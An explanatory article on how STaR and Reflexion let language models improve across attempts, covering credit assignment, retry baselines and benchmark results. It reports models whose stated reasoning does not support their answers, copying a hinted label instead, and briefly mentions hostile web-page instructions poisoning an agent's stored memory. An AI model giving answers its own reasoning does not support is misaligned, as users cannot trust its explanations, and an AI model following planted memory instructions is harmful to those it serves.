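# Reflexion and STaR: How Language Models Learn from One Attempt to the Next

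## Trials, policies and rewards for whole attempts

STaR and Reflexion both use the scores of a large language model's earlier attempts at a task to improve its later ones. A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its prompt, the text it receives, and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) changes the weights by having a model answer thousands of questions with written reasoning, then training it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt, and puts that note in the prompt of the next attempt.

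A trial, which many papers call an episode, is one attempt at a task, from the start to the final score. Its trajectory is the full record of text, actions and observations, in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines "trial" and "trajectory" nearly the same way, and separates the trajectory from the outcome. For example, a trajectory may end with the statement that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. An evaluator is whatever scores a trial, whether an answer key, a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another model.

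### The policy and its four ingredients

A policy is the rule by which the model picks its next output. It has four ingredients:

π(next output | x, h, m; θ)

Here *x* is the task, *h* is the history of the current trial so far, *m* is any memory carried over from earlier trials, and *θ* stands for the weights. The model receives *x*, *h* and *m* as text in one prompt, but the notation separates them because they last for different lengths of time. The policy gives probabilities, so two trials with identical inputs and weights can still go differently. Shinn and colleagues similarly defined their policy as a memory paired with a set of weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) likewise describes two ways experience can affect later behavior, through the prompt and through the weights.

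Reasoning inside a trial changes only the history *h*. In the simplest kind, chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text that the next step continues. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended this to agents, which are models that act in an environment and observe the results. A ReAct agent, whose weights stay frozen, alternates between actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and thoughts, such as a plan or a note on what remains to do. An action returns an observation from the environment, while a thought only lengthens the history.

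The effect on accuracy was mixed. ReAct judged 60.9% of factual claims correctly on the Fever benchmark, compared with 56.3% for chain of thought, but it scored 27.4% to chain of thought's 29.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia passages. When Yao and colleagues labeled a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, including loops in which the agent repeated the same thoughts and actions, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct's performance comes from alternating thoughts and actions. It attributes the performance on tasks like ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the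 task itself.

The reset at the end of a trial erases the agent's thoughts along with the rest of *h*. An agent that discovers on its fortieth move that the lamp is on the desk will start the next trial searching the drawers again. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) describes Reflexion as a response to this limit. Just before the reset, a Reflexion agent writes a note that is in effect a summary of *h* and stores it in *m*.

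### Lessons in the prompt and lessons in the weights

A change to *m* lasts as long as someone keeps the text and supplies it to the model. Shinn and colleagues usually kept one to three notes, to fit the prompt limits of models at the time. Without the notes, the model is the same as before, because every session starts from the same frozen weights, as *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out. Stored text can also get worse as it is updated. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that kept rewriting their lessons and ended up doing worse on the problems the lessons came from. In one comparison, accuracy was 43.2% when the notes were rewritten in place, 50.0% when new notes were only added, and 76.6% when the raw trajectories were kept without summarizing. A change to *θ* needs no upkeep and lasts until the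 next round of training.

The two also differ in which tasks they affect. A Reflexion note is included only in later trials of the same task. New weights affect the response to every prompt. STaR relies on this, since practice on some questions should help with others, but it also means that a harmful update can worsen performance on other tasks. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) treats interference among lessons that share the same weights as a reason to keep some of them in external memory. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Their performance often collapsed on hard tasks that were missing from their training. Agents trained to consult retrieved records of past trials generally did best on those tasks.

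Text memory requires no training but adds computation at every use. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) put the computation needed to run one model as proportional to the length of its context plus one, so a prompt twice as long takes about twice as much computation to process. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once but doesn't make later prompts longer, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026) says the reason to move experience into weights is to avoid the computation and length limits that come with prompts. It therefore makes sense to train a lesson into *θ* if a million future prompts will need it, but not if it is only for the next three attempts at one puzzle.

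Text is much easier to inspect and undo than a change to the weights. A person can read a note and correct or delete it with almost no effort, but removing a single lesson from the weights is hard. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tried three removal methods on the model Llama-3.1-8B, scoring how well its answers matched reference answers. The most forceful method cut the score on the unwanted material from 49.8% to 27.0%, but it also cut the score on material the model was meant to keep from 50.2% to 34.4%. A gentler method did little harm but also removed little. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights always works, but it loses every other lesson learned since. Text memory is also vulnerable if an agent saves notes automatically and nobody reads them. A hostile instruction hidden in one web page can then enter *m* and influence every later trial, a risk that *Contextual Agentic Memory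 is a Memo, Not True Memory* also describes.

### Which loop is the outer one

Broadly, the outer loop in both methods is the cycle that changes *m* or *θ* between trials. The term's exact meaning in a paper depends on what is nested inside the loop. In the published STaR algorithm, the "outer loop" is the whole cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, and the inner loop is the fine-tuning step.

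Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains systems to learn quickly, divides the inner and outer loops differently. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the inner loop as adaptation to one task and the outer loop as the slower training across many tasks that improves this adaptation. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to language models, with writing reflections between attempts as the inner loop and training the weights as the outer loop. Reflexion's cycle is therefore an outer loop relative to the reasoning within a trial and an inner loop relative to any training that improves the reflections.

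The meaning of "trial" varies too, because in both of these works it refers to the whole series of attempts at a task. Surveys also differ in how they use the label "intra-test-time". *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for updates inside an episode, but *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) applies it to Reflexion because Reflexion's notes serve the task at hand. Readers can settle most of these disagreements by asking which of *h*, *m* and *θ* changes and what erases the change.

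### One score for many steps

STaR and Reflexion both use a trajectory-level reward, a single score for a whole trial, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an agent must book the cheapest train from Leeds to York that arrives before noon on 4 March. It opens the booking site but sets the date to 4 May. It then lists the trains, removes those that arrive after noon, sorts the rest by price and pays for the cheapest. Every step after the date is correct, but the ticket is for the wrong day, so the evaluator returns 0.

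Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a trial caused its score. The score of 0 doesn't identify those steps. A training method that spreads the score evenly over the trajectory will make both the wrong date and sorting by price less likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes the same effect in long agent runs, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound actions after it all receive the same penalty. The problem is worse in longer trials. A solution to a school arithmetic problem may run to 500 tokens, while agents in one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per trial, still with one score at the end.

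Successes have the opposite problem. STaR keeps a whole piece of reasoning if the final answer is right, so false steps that didn't prevent a right answer also go into the training data. In Reflexion, the model has to read the failed trajectory and identify the step at fault. Shinn and colleagues explicitly describe this as credit assignment and say it is difficult.

Zhang offers a definition precise enough to test. Go back to the exact state before a step. From there, compare the average score after the step the agent took with the average score after some alternative, letting the same policy finish the trial under the same evaluator:

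credit = E[R | step taken] − E[R | alternative]

where R is the reward and E the average over many runs. If choosing 4 March would have led to success nine times in ten, the choice of 4 May has a credit of −0.9. Sorting by price, compared with sorting by departure time, has a credit of zero, since the trial was already lost. Compared with going back to check the date, however, sorting comes out negative. The answer depends on the alternative, and Zhang insists that researchers state which one they mean.

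The test also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and many cannot. The written record is a poor substitute. Zhang gives a case in which the agent's choice always happens to match a hidden fact and always succeeds. The record then never shows what reward the other choice would have received, so it is consistent with the agent's choice having either helped or hurt. Estimating credit step by step is possible in practice, but *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the finer estimates are noisier.

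### Trying again without learning

A model that fails a task may pass it the next time by luck. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *k* trials succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3, this comes to 0.66 after three trials, 0.88 after six and 0.99 after twelve. Neither *m* nor *θ* changes, so a rising curve of solved tasks is not by itself evidence of learning. Any claim of learning across trials needs a control of independent retries with the same model, the same number of trials and the same evaluator deciding when to stop, but nothing carried over.

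Researchers have to run this control rather than calculate it from the first-trial success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give each problem its own *p* and average the chance of solving it within *k* attempts over the problems, which yields 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]. If half of a set of tasks have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0, the average *p* is again 0.3, but twelve retries solve 50% of the tasks, not the 99% calculated by using the average *p* for every task.

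On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with a baseline agent that restarted after failures without reflecting. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while the Reflexion agent went on to complete 130 of 134 tasks. Later comparisons have been less favorable to Reflexion. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested simple retries on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of their baselines tried each problem up to five times, with slightly more random output each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run than this baseline. Potamitis (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that plain retries often beat more sophisticated schemes. Jiang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three attempts per task, and Reflexion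 scored slightly below repeated ReAct on all three benchmarks in their main comparison. On the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, Reflexion scored 12.1% and repeated ReAct 12.5%.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful version of the control. It gave three models up to six trials on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page exercises, and on WebShop, a simulated online store. All methods shared the same first trial, so they differed only in what they did after a failure. The comparison included Reflexion and two later ways of maintaining written lessons, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which Bai and colleagues adapted to learn from failures on a single task. The figures are percentages of tasks solved within six trials.

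| Benchmark and model | Retry, no memory | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | ACE (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
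| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

Reflexion's 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is very unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval: 8 to 25 points). But with GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion did worse than retrying on both benchmarks. A note about a failure narrows what the agent tries next, which helps when the note is correct, but a wrong note wastes the remaining trials.

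The benefit of reflection also depends on the number of trials. In *DecompGym* (2026), where models write programs for large optimization problems, 119 first attempts failed. A single retry with reflection solved 94 of these problems, while a fresh start solved 67. By the tenth attempt the gap had shrunk to seven, because repeated attempts eventually solve any problem with a reasonable chance of success on each try. The reflecting model also received its previous program, so some of its early lead may have come from that rather than from reflection. An early lead is most useful when trials are slow or expensive.

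Researchers can test a change to the weights more simply. They can give the model new questions before and after training and allow one trial on each, so that repeated tries can't raise the score by luck.

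## STaR (2022): fine-tuning on reasoning that reached the right answer

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, adapts expert iteration, a method first used to train programs to play board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their system combined a fast neural network, called the apprentice, with a slower tree search, called the expert. The apprentice proposed a move straight from the position, while the expert ran 10,000 simulated games before each move, which made it the stronger player.

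In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, and the expert searched from those positions for better moves. Anthony and colleagues then trained a new apprentice from scratch to imitate the expert's moves. The new apprentice steered the next round's search toward promising moves, so the expert improved too. In one test, a search guided by a network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The finished system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament-winning Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

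In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues keep the cycle of producing unusually good outputs and then imitating them, but they use an answer key as the expert instead of tree search. The model writes a rationale (the reasoning before its answer), and STaR discards the attempts whose answers don't match the key. This requires only a large set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples. But the feedback is much coarser than in Hex, where the search provided a move for every position, because an answer key can only be used to accept or reject a whole rationale.

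### The algorithm

STaR starts with a pretrained model M, a dataset of questions with correct answers but no reasoning, and a handful of worked examples that do include reasoning. Round *n* then goes as follows, where M₀ is simply a copy of M:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and have the current model, Mₙ₋₁, write a rationale and an answer.
2. Put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and have Mₙ₋₁ write a rationale and an answer again.
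3. Keep the rationales from step 1 that ended in the correct answer.
4. For the questions that the model got wrong in step 1, keep the rationales from step 2 that ended in the correct answer, and delete the hint from the prompt.
5. Fine-tune the original model M on everything kept. The result is Mₙ.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

The worked examples form a few-shot prompt, which shows the model the format to follow. Zelikman and colleagues used ten examples for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The rationale is that the answer should be where groceries go before checkout, and a cart fits best. The model then writes a rationale and answer for a new question in the same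 style.

Steps 2 and 4 are rationalization. Without them, a question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training data, and improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions. For the hinted attempt, the prompt marks the right option with the word "CORRECT". This lets the model work backward from the answer, which is often easier than finding it. STaR deletes the hint before training because the model won't have one for new questions. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to write, from the question alone, reasoning that it could previously write only when given the answer. Later self-distillation methods also do this.

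Step 5 returns to the original model in every round. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Each round discards the weights of Mₙ₋₁, so progress carries over only through the rationales that Mₙ₋₁ wrote. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compared restarting with fine-tuning the previous round's model further. Accuracy on the training task was similar, but restarting gave much better results on other tasks. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) lists several descendants of STaR that instead keep training the same model from one round to the next.

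### A policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1

Fine-tuning on filtered rationales looks like ordinary imitation, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates a policy gradient, a training method that makes outputs more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Take a question *x*. The model with weights θ writes a rationale *r* and an answer *y* with probability p(r, y | x; θ). The reward R(y) is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The expected reward, which is the chance of a correct answer, is

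J(θ) = Σ p(r, y | x; θ) · R(y)

where the sum runs over every rationale and answer the model could write. To raise J, training needs its gradient ∇J, the direction of change in the weights that increases J fastest. The reward doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient acts only on the probability:

∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇p(r, y | x; θ)

Nobody can add up every possible rationale. But calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over what the model actually writes:

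∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇log p(r, y | x; θ) ]

We can estimate this average by sampling some attempts, multiplying ∇log p for each by its reward, and taking the mean. An attempt with reward 0 adds nothing, while an attempt with reward 1 adds ∇log p, the same gradient that fine-tuning on that attempt follows. Filtering out the wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore the same calculation as multiplying by a 0/1 reward.

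Failed attempts therefore contribute nothing to the update. If five attempts at a question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the update comes entirely from the two successes. If all five fail, there is no update, even if one was nearly right. A wrong rationale becomes less likely only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and training raises those of the successful rationales. Many later methods subtract a baseline from the reward so that failures directly lower the probability of the text that led to them.

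Training on successes alone may also affect a model's confidence. *EpiCaR* (2026) used STaR as a baseline and describes STaR's accuracy gains as often coming with a large loss of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A plausible reason is that none of the training text ends in a wrong answer.

The derivation also shows how STaR assigns credit within a success. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

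log p(r, y | x; θ) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | x, earlier tokens; θ)

The reward R(y) multiplies every term of this sum, so each token of a successful attempt gets a weight of 1. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a solution that contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45. STaR keeps this solution, and training on it makes "50" more likely after "9 × 5 =", just as it makes the correct steps more likely.

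STaR departs from the exact policy gradient in several ways. One is greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token instead of sampling. This makes the estimate less noisy, but the model produces the same single attempt at each question until its weights change. Suppose 40% of sampled rationales for a question would reach the right answer, but the greedy one doesn't. Policy-gradient training would learn from the 40%, whereas STaR learns nothing from that question without a hint.

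STaR also takes many training steps on one batch of rationales. The formula assumes that the attempts come from the model being trained, which would stop being true after the first step. In STaR it is false from the start, because Mₙ₋₁ generates the rationales and M trains on them. Singh and colleagues, whose method also samples from a fixed earlier model, note that generating the data separately from training takes much less compute for a large model than sampling again after every update.

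The hinted rationales depart furthest from the formula. They are off-policy, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the one the formula averages over. The model wrote them with the answer in view, but training treats them as if it had written them without. The standard correction multiplies each one by the ratio of its two probabilities:

weight = p(r, y | x) / p(r, y | x, hint)

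If the model would write a certain rationale once in 10,000 attempts without the hint and once in 100 with it, the weight that corrects for the hint is 0.01, but STaR uses a weight of 1. Applying the correction would defeat the purpose of rationalization, which is to teach reasoning that the model rarely produces by itself. Zelikman and colleagues note that the unhinted rationales are the ones the model was already most confident in, so they change the model's parameters less than the hinted ones do, at least in the first round.

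### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights. They used CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps of calculation. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, few-shot with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
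| LaMDA (137 billion weights), few-shot with rationales | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger than GPT-J) fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | – |

STaR is best compared with GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone, which had the same questions and answer key but no reasoning. STaR beat it on CommonsenseQA by 8.8 points without rationalization and by 12.5 points with it, despite never training on the questions it failed to solve. Rationalization raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%. The model solved 78.2% of the training questions without a hint and needed one for another 8.5%, so training on hinted rationales seems to have helped it solve more questions unaided.

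Some of the smaller differences mean little. The half-point gap between STaR and GPT-3 is about six of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA development questions used for scoring, and the gain from rationalization on GSM8K is about eight of 1,319 test questions. Zelikman and colleagues also ran STaR until accuracy leveled off and reported the best result, which tends to inflate the scores a little. The worked examples in the training prompts turned out to be important. When they were left out, STaR without rationalization scored 60.9% on CommonsenseQA, hardly better than training on answers alone.

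The third task was adding two whole numbers of up to five digits each. The rationale was a scratchpad in which the model added one pair of digits per line and noted the carry. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples. One round of STaR with rationalization raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads reached 76.3%. Rationalization let the model improve on several lengths at once, while without it the model generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next. In a further run with longer sums in the training data, the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on.

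These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 4-billion-weight model in Xinyu Zhang's 2026 experiments scored 80.5% on GSM8K before any self-training. The basic STaR method can also help less when the model is stronger to begin with. *Through the Lens of Contrast* (2026) applied STaR to Qwen2.5VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Scores rose by 2.2 to 3.0 points on three benchmarks and fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points on three others, for an average change of −0.1.

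Zelikman and colleagues also checked whether the rationales had improved. They took 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR training. For each question, they collected one rationale from before training, one from after, and one that a person had written for an earlier dataset. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the rationales for ten questions by how well they justified the answer. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one than the reverse (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one (p < 0.001).

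The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because many of the human rationales were careless. The sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times in that dataset, and the crowdworkers' test included it as the justification for fungus growing in caves. Zelikman and colleagues took the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence of human-level reasoning. The ranking also measured how convincing a rationale was, and a model could settle on an answer first and then write a good argument for it. They acknowledge that this is difficult, if not impossible, to rule out.

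### Right answers from wrong reasoning

How many rationales pass STaR's answer check by luck depends on how easy it is to be right without sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly, and answers correctly, on 40% of questions and guesses at random on the other 60%. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right, which is 12% of all questions. STaR then keeps a rationale for 52% of the questions, and 12/52 of these, about 23%, are bad. With two options, half of the guesses are right, and the bad share rises to 30/70, or about 43%. The general formula is

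bad share = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

where *s* is the share of questions on which the reasoning is sound and *g* is the chance of being right without it.

CommonsenseQA questions have five options, but *g* is probably higher than a fifth, because simple cues, such as which option is closest in meaning to the question, are enough to answer about 30% of them correctly. At that rate, the bad share in the example is 31%. Zelikman and colleagues collected several kinds of faulty rationale with correct answers, including what they call red herrings, true statements that don't support the conclusion. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. STaR would train on this rationale because the answer is correct.

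The calculation helps to explain why more random sampling made STaR worse. Instead of using rationalization, one could raise the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and try each hard question several times. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse than STaR without rationalization. In the example with five options, ten independent guesses include a right one 89% of the time. If STaR kept one rationale that reached the right answer per question, the bad share would rise from 23% to 57%, because every newly "solved" question would be a lucky guess. Randomness can also disrupt otherwise sound reasoning, which lowers *s*.

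Guessing can't fully explain the damage, because it was clearest in addition, where a random guess is almost never right. There the scratchpads degenerated into meaningless text and the model stopped improving. Perhaps the model had learned to add short numbers directly, so that a correct sum could follow a garbled scratchpad, but Zelikman and colleagues did not test this. Sampling at a higher temperature isn't always harmful, either. Singh and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem from PaLM 2, a much larger model, and got substantial gains on competition mathematics and programming. A model that reasons well on most questions guesses on fewer of them. With five options and *s* at 80%, guesses produce only about 5% of the correct answers from single attempts.

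Yes-or-no questions and other choices between two options are the hardest case for STaR. Zelikman and colleagues listed them as a limitation and left the filtering of bad reasoning there as an open problem. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, had this problem when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge which of two responses was better. They took the correct answers from a dataset of AI-feedback preferences and, as in STaR, fine-tuned on the rationales that picked the preferred response. The trained judge agreed with the dataset 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.75% before training. If a judge either knows the answer or guesses between two options, its lucky guesses are as common as its errors, so at 67.75% accuracy nearly half of its correct judgments are luck. The data did contain something to learn, since a variant that also trained on the failed judgments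 reached 73.9%.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning even when answers are open-ended and blind guessing hardly ever works. Xinyu Zhang had Qwen3-4B-Thinking write eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and about 78% of the solutions reached the right answer. A program then checked those correct-answer solutions for arithmetic errors, quantities that changed value without explanation, and counts that were negative or not whole numbers. About 34% of them failed at least one check.

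Zhang calls all of these lucky guesses, which is probably too strong. The program finds quantities by matching words, and one wrong sum in four is enough to fail the arithmetic check, even if the model later corrected it. Removing these solutions still helped. With filtering on answers alone, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.6% by the third round, then fell to 85.8% by the fifth. When Zhang also required solutions to pass the checks, accuracy reached 91.0% in the fifth round and was still rising.

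A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites a model that did so despite calculating ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues sorted cases like this into six types. In one type, the model assumes something that happens to be true, such as that a triangle is equilateral. In another, it tests a rule on a few numbers and concludes that it holds for all of them. The "miracle steps" in the title are sudden jumps from confused working to the correct result.

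To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% for the other types. They conclude that the model had probably memorized many of the answers in pretraining. For such problems, *g* is far above the chance of a random guess, even when the answer could be any whole number up to 999.

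Leading models of 2025 made such errors too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers to these problems and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were chosen to provoke the error, these rates are a poor guide to how common it is in general.

### The weakness of hinted rationales

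A hint weakens the answer check because the model can copy the correct answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote first. In the calculation, *g* rises toward 1. If hints never helped the model reason, the 60% of questions without sound reasoning would all enter the training data with bad rationales. Rationalization is therefore useful only if hints lead the model to sound reasoning often enough.

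Zelikman and colleagues examined a random sample of the rationales GPT-J wrote with hints before any fine-tuning. Many followed a fixed pattern: the answer must have a certain property, the correct option has it, so the correct option is the answer. They thought this resembled template-matching more than reasoning. Some rationales didn't follow even this pattern. Asked to explain why a courthouse is likely to be in the center of town, GPT-J wrote a sentence about state capitals and then concluded that the answer was the center of town.

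Leaving hints in the training data caused a more obvious problem. Zelikman and colleagues tried this in some experiments to keep the model from losing its ability to rationalize over many rounds. The model learned that the final answer always matches the hint, so it could give answers that its reasoning didn't support. One example question asks where Billy might be if he is having coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued for the airport, since people wait for flights there, but answered "train station", the option marked as correct.

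Newer models take similar shortcuts. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with the correct label in its prompt often wrote, in effect, that the activity was malicious because the prompt said so. The researchers extensively rewrote the instructions and had another model reject any rationale that didn't read like an independent analysis. These changes remove the obvious cases but do less about the problem that *See, Think, Learn* (2025) describes, where a rationale written with the answer in view looks correct but still contains flawed reasoning.

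Later results with rationalization were mostly negative. Singh and colleagues left it out after early experiments in which it substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. Koh and colleagues switched it off for mathematics because it made results noticeably worse. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on rationales written with the answer in view. On new examples from its training dataset, it did far better than a judge trained only on unhinted successes, but on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons, it did worse than the model before any training. They suspect that the hinted rationales were too unlike the model's own writing for it to reproduce that kind of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

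Addition remains the clearest success for rationalization, possibly because the scratchpad tightly constrains the answer. A wrong line usually leads to a wrong sum, even with the hint in the prompt, so the answer check still removes many bad rationales. Rationales for everyday questions don't constrain the answer this way, since "therefore, the answer is a tree" can follow almost any sentence.

### Which models and questions it works for

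STaR can only strengthen reasoning that a model already produces some of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't begin to improve even on addition. They concluded that a model's few-shot accuracy must be above chance before the first round. If it isn't, *s* is zero, and every rationale that passes the check reached the right answer by luck.

Whether STaR works depends on more than the model's size. Koh and colleagues found that neither STaR nor any of the variants they tested improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K. The methods worked when they switched to Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of similar size.

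Even when STaR works, it spends most of its training on questions that the model can already answer. In one of Koh and colleagues' experiments, on a science quiz, the easiest questions entered the training data 10 to 13 times over ten rounds and the hardest only once or twice. Of the questions that had received the least training, 72.4% were still in the bottom quarter three rounds later. The model is right by luck more often on harder questions, so when Koh and colleagues deliberately chose harder ones, the number of right answers with flawed reasoning rose by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o. To address this, they included more easy questions while the model was weak and phased them out as its accuracy improved.

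## Reflexion (2023): keeping written lessons between trials

Reflexion writes lessons only after failed attempts, whereas STaR learns nothing from a failure unless the model is given a hint. Shinn and colleagues presented Reflexion as a less demanding alternative to reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts and a lot of computation to change the weights.

### Three roles and a loop

In Reflexion, an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a note about what went wrong. The actor is a language model, either a ReAct agent or one that uses chain of thought. The self-reflection model is a language model with a different prompt. The evaluator can be one too, but most of the main results relied on a simple rule, an answer key or a set of tests. The loop goes as follows:

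1. The actor attempts the task with the memory *m* in its prompt. In the first trial, *m* is empty.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory.
3. The loop ends if the trajectory passes or no trials remain.
4. If the trajectory fails, the self-reflection model reads it, together with the score and any reflections already in *m*, and writes a new reflection.
5. The new reflection goes into *m*, the task returns to its starting state, and the next trial begins.

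Shinn and colleagues call the trajectory short-term memory and the reflections long-term memory. They kept only the last three reflections for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, and only the last one for programming. With a limit of three, the prompt for the twelfth trial contains the notes from trials 9 to 11. A lesson from the second trial stays in the prompt only if later notes repeat it, which is possible because the self-reflection model reads the earlier notes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reimplemented Reflexion with the same limit, to save tokens, but its evaluator scores the history after every action rather than at the end of the trial.

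### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the loop with an ALFWorld task in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The room contains a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look. The agent planned to find a mug and then a lamp, and it began with the drawers. When it eventually reached desk 1, it found both a mug and a desk lamp, and picked up the mug.

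The agent then wrote that it needed to find a lamp. It listed the likely places, starting with desk 1, where it was already standing. The command to go there had no effect, so it moved on to desk 2. That desk held another mug, a bowl, an alarm clock and two pencils, but the agent wrote that it had found a desk lamp. It tried twice to use the lamp, nothing happened, and the trial failed.

In its reflection, the agent wrote that it had failed because it searched in the wrong order and should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. It planned to go there in the next trial, find the lamp, and then look for the mug.

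The second trial took three actions. The agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

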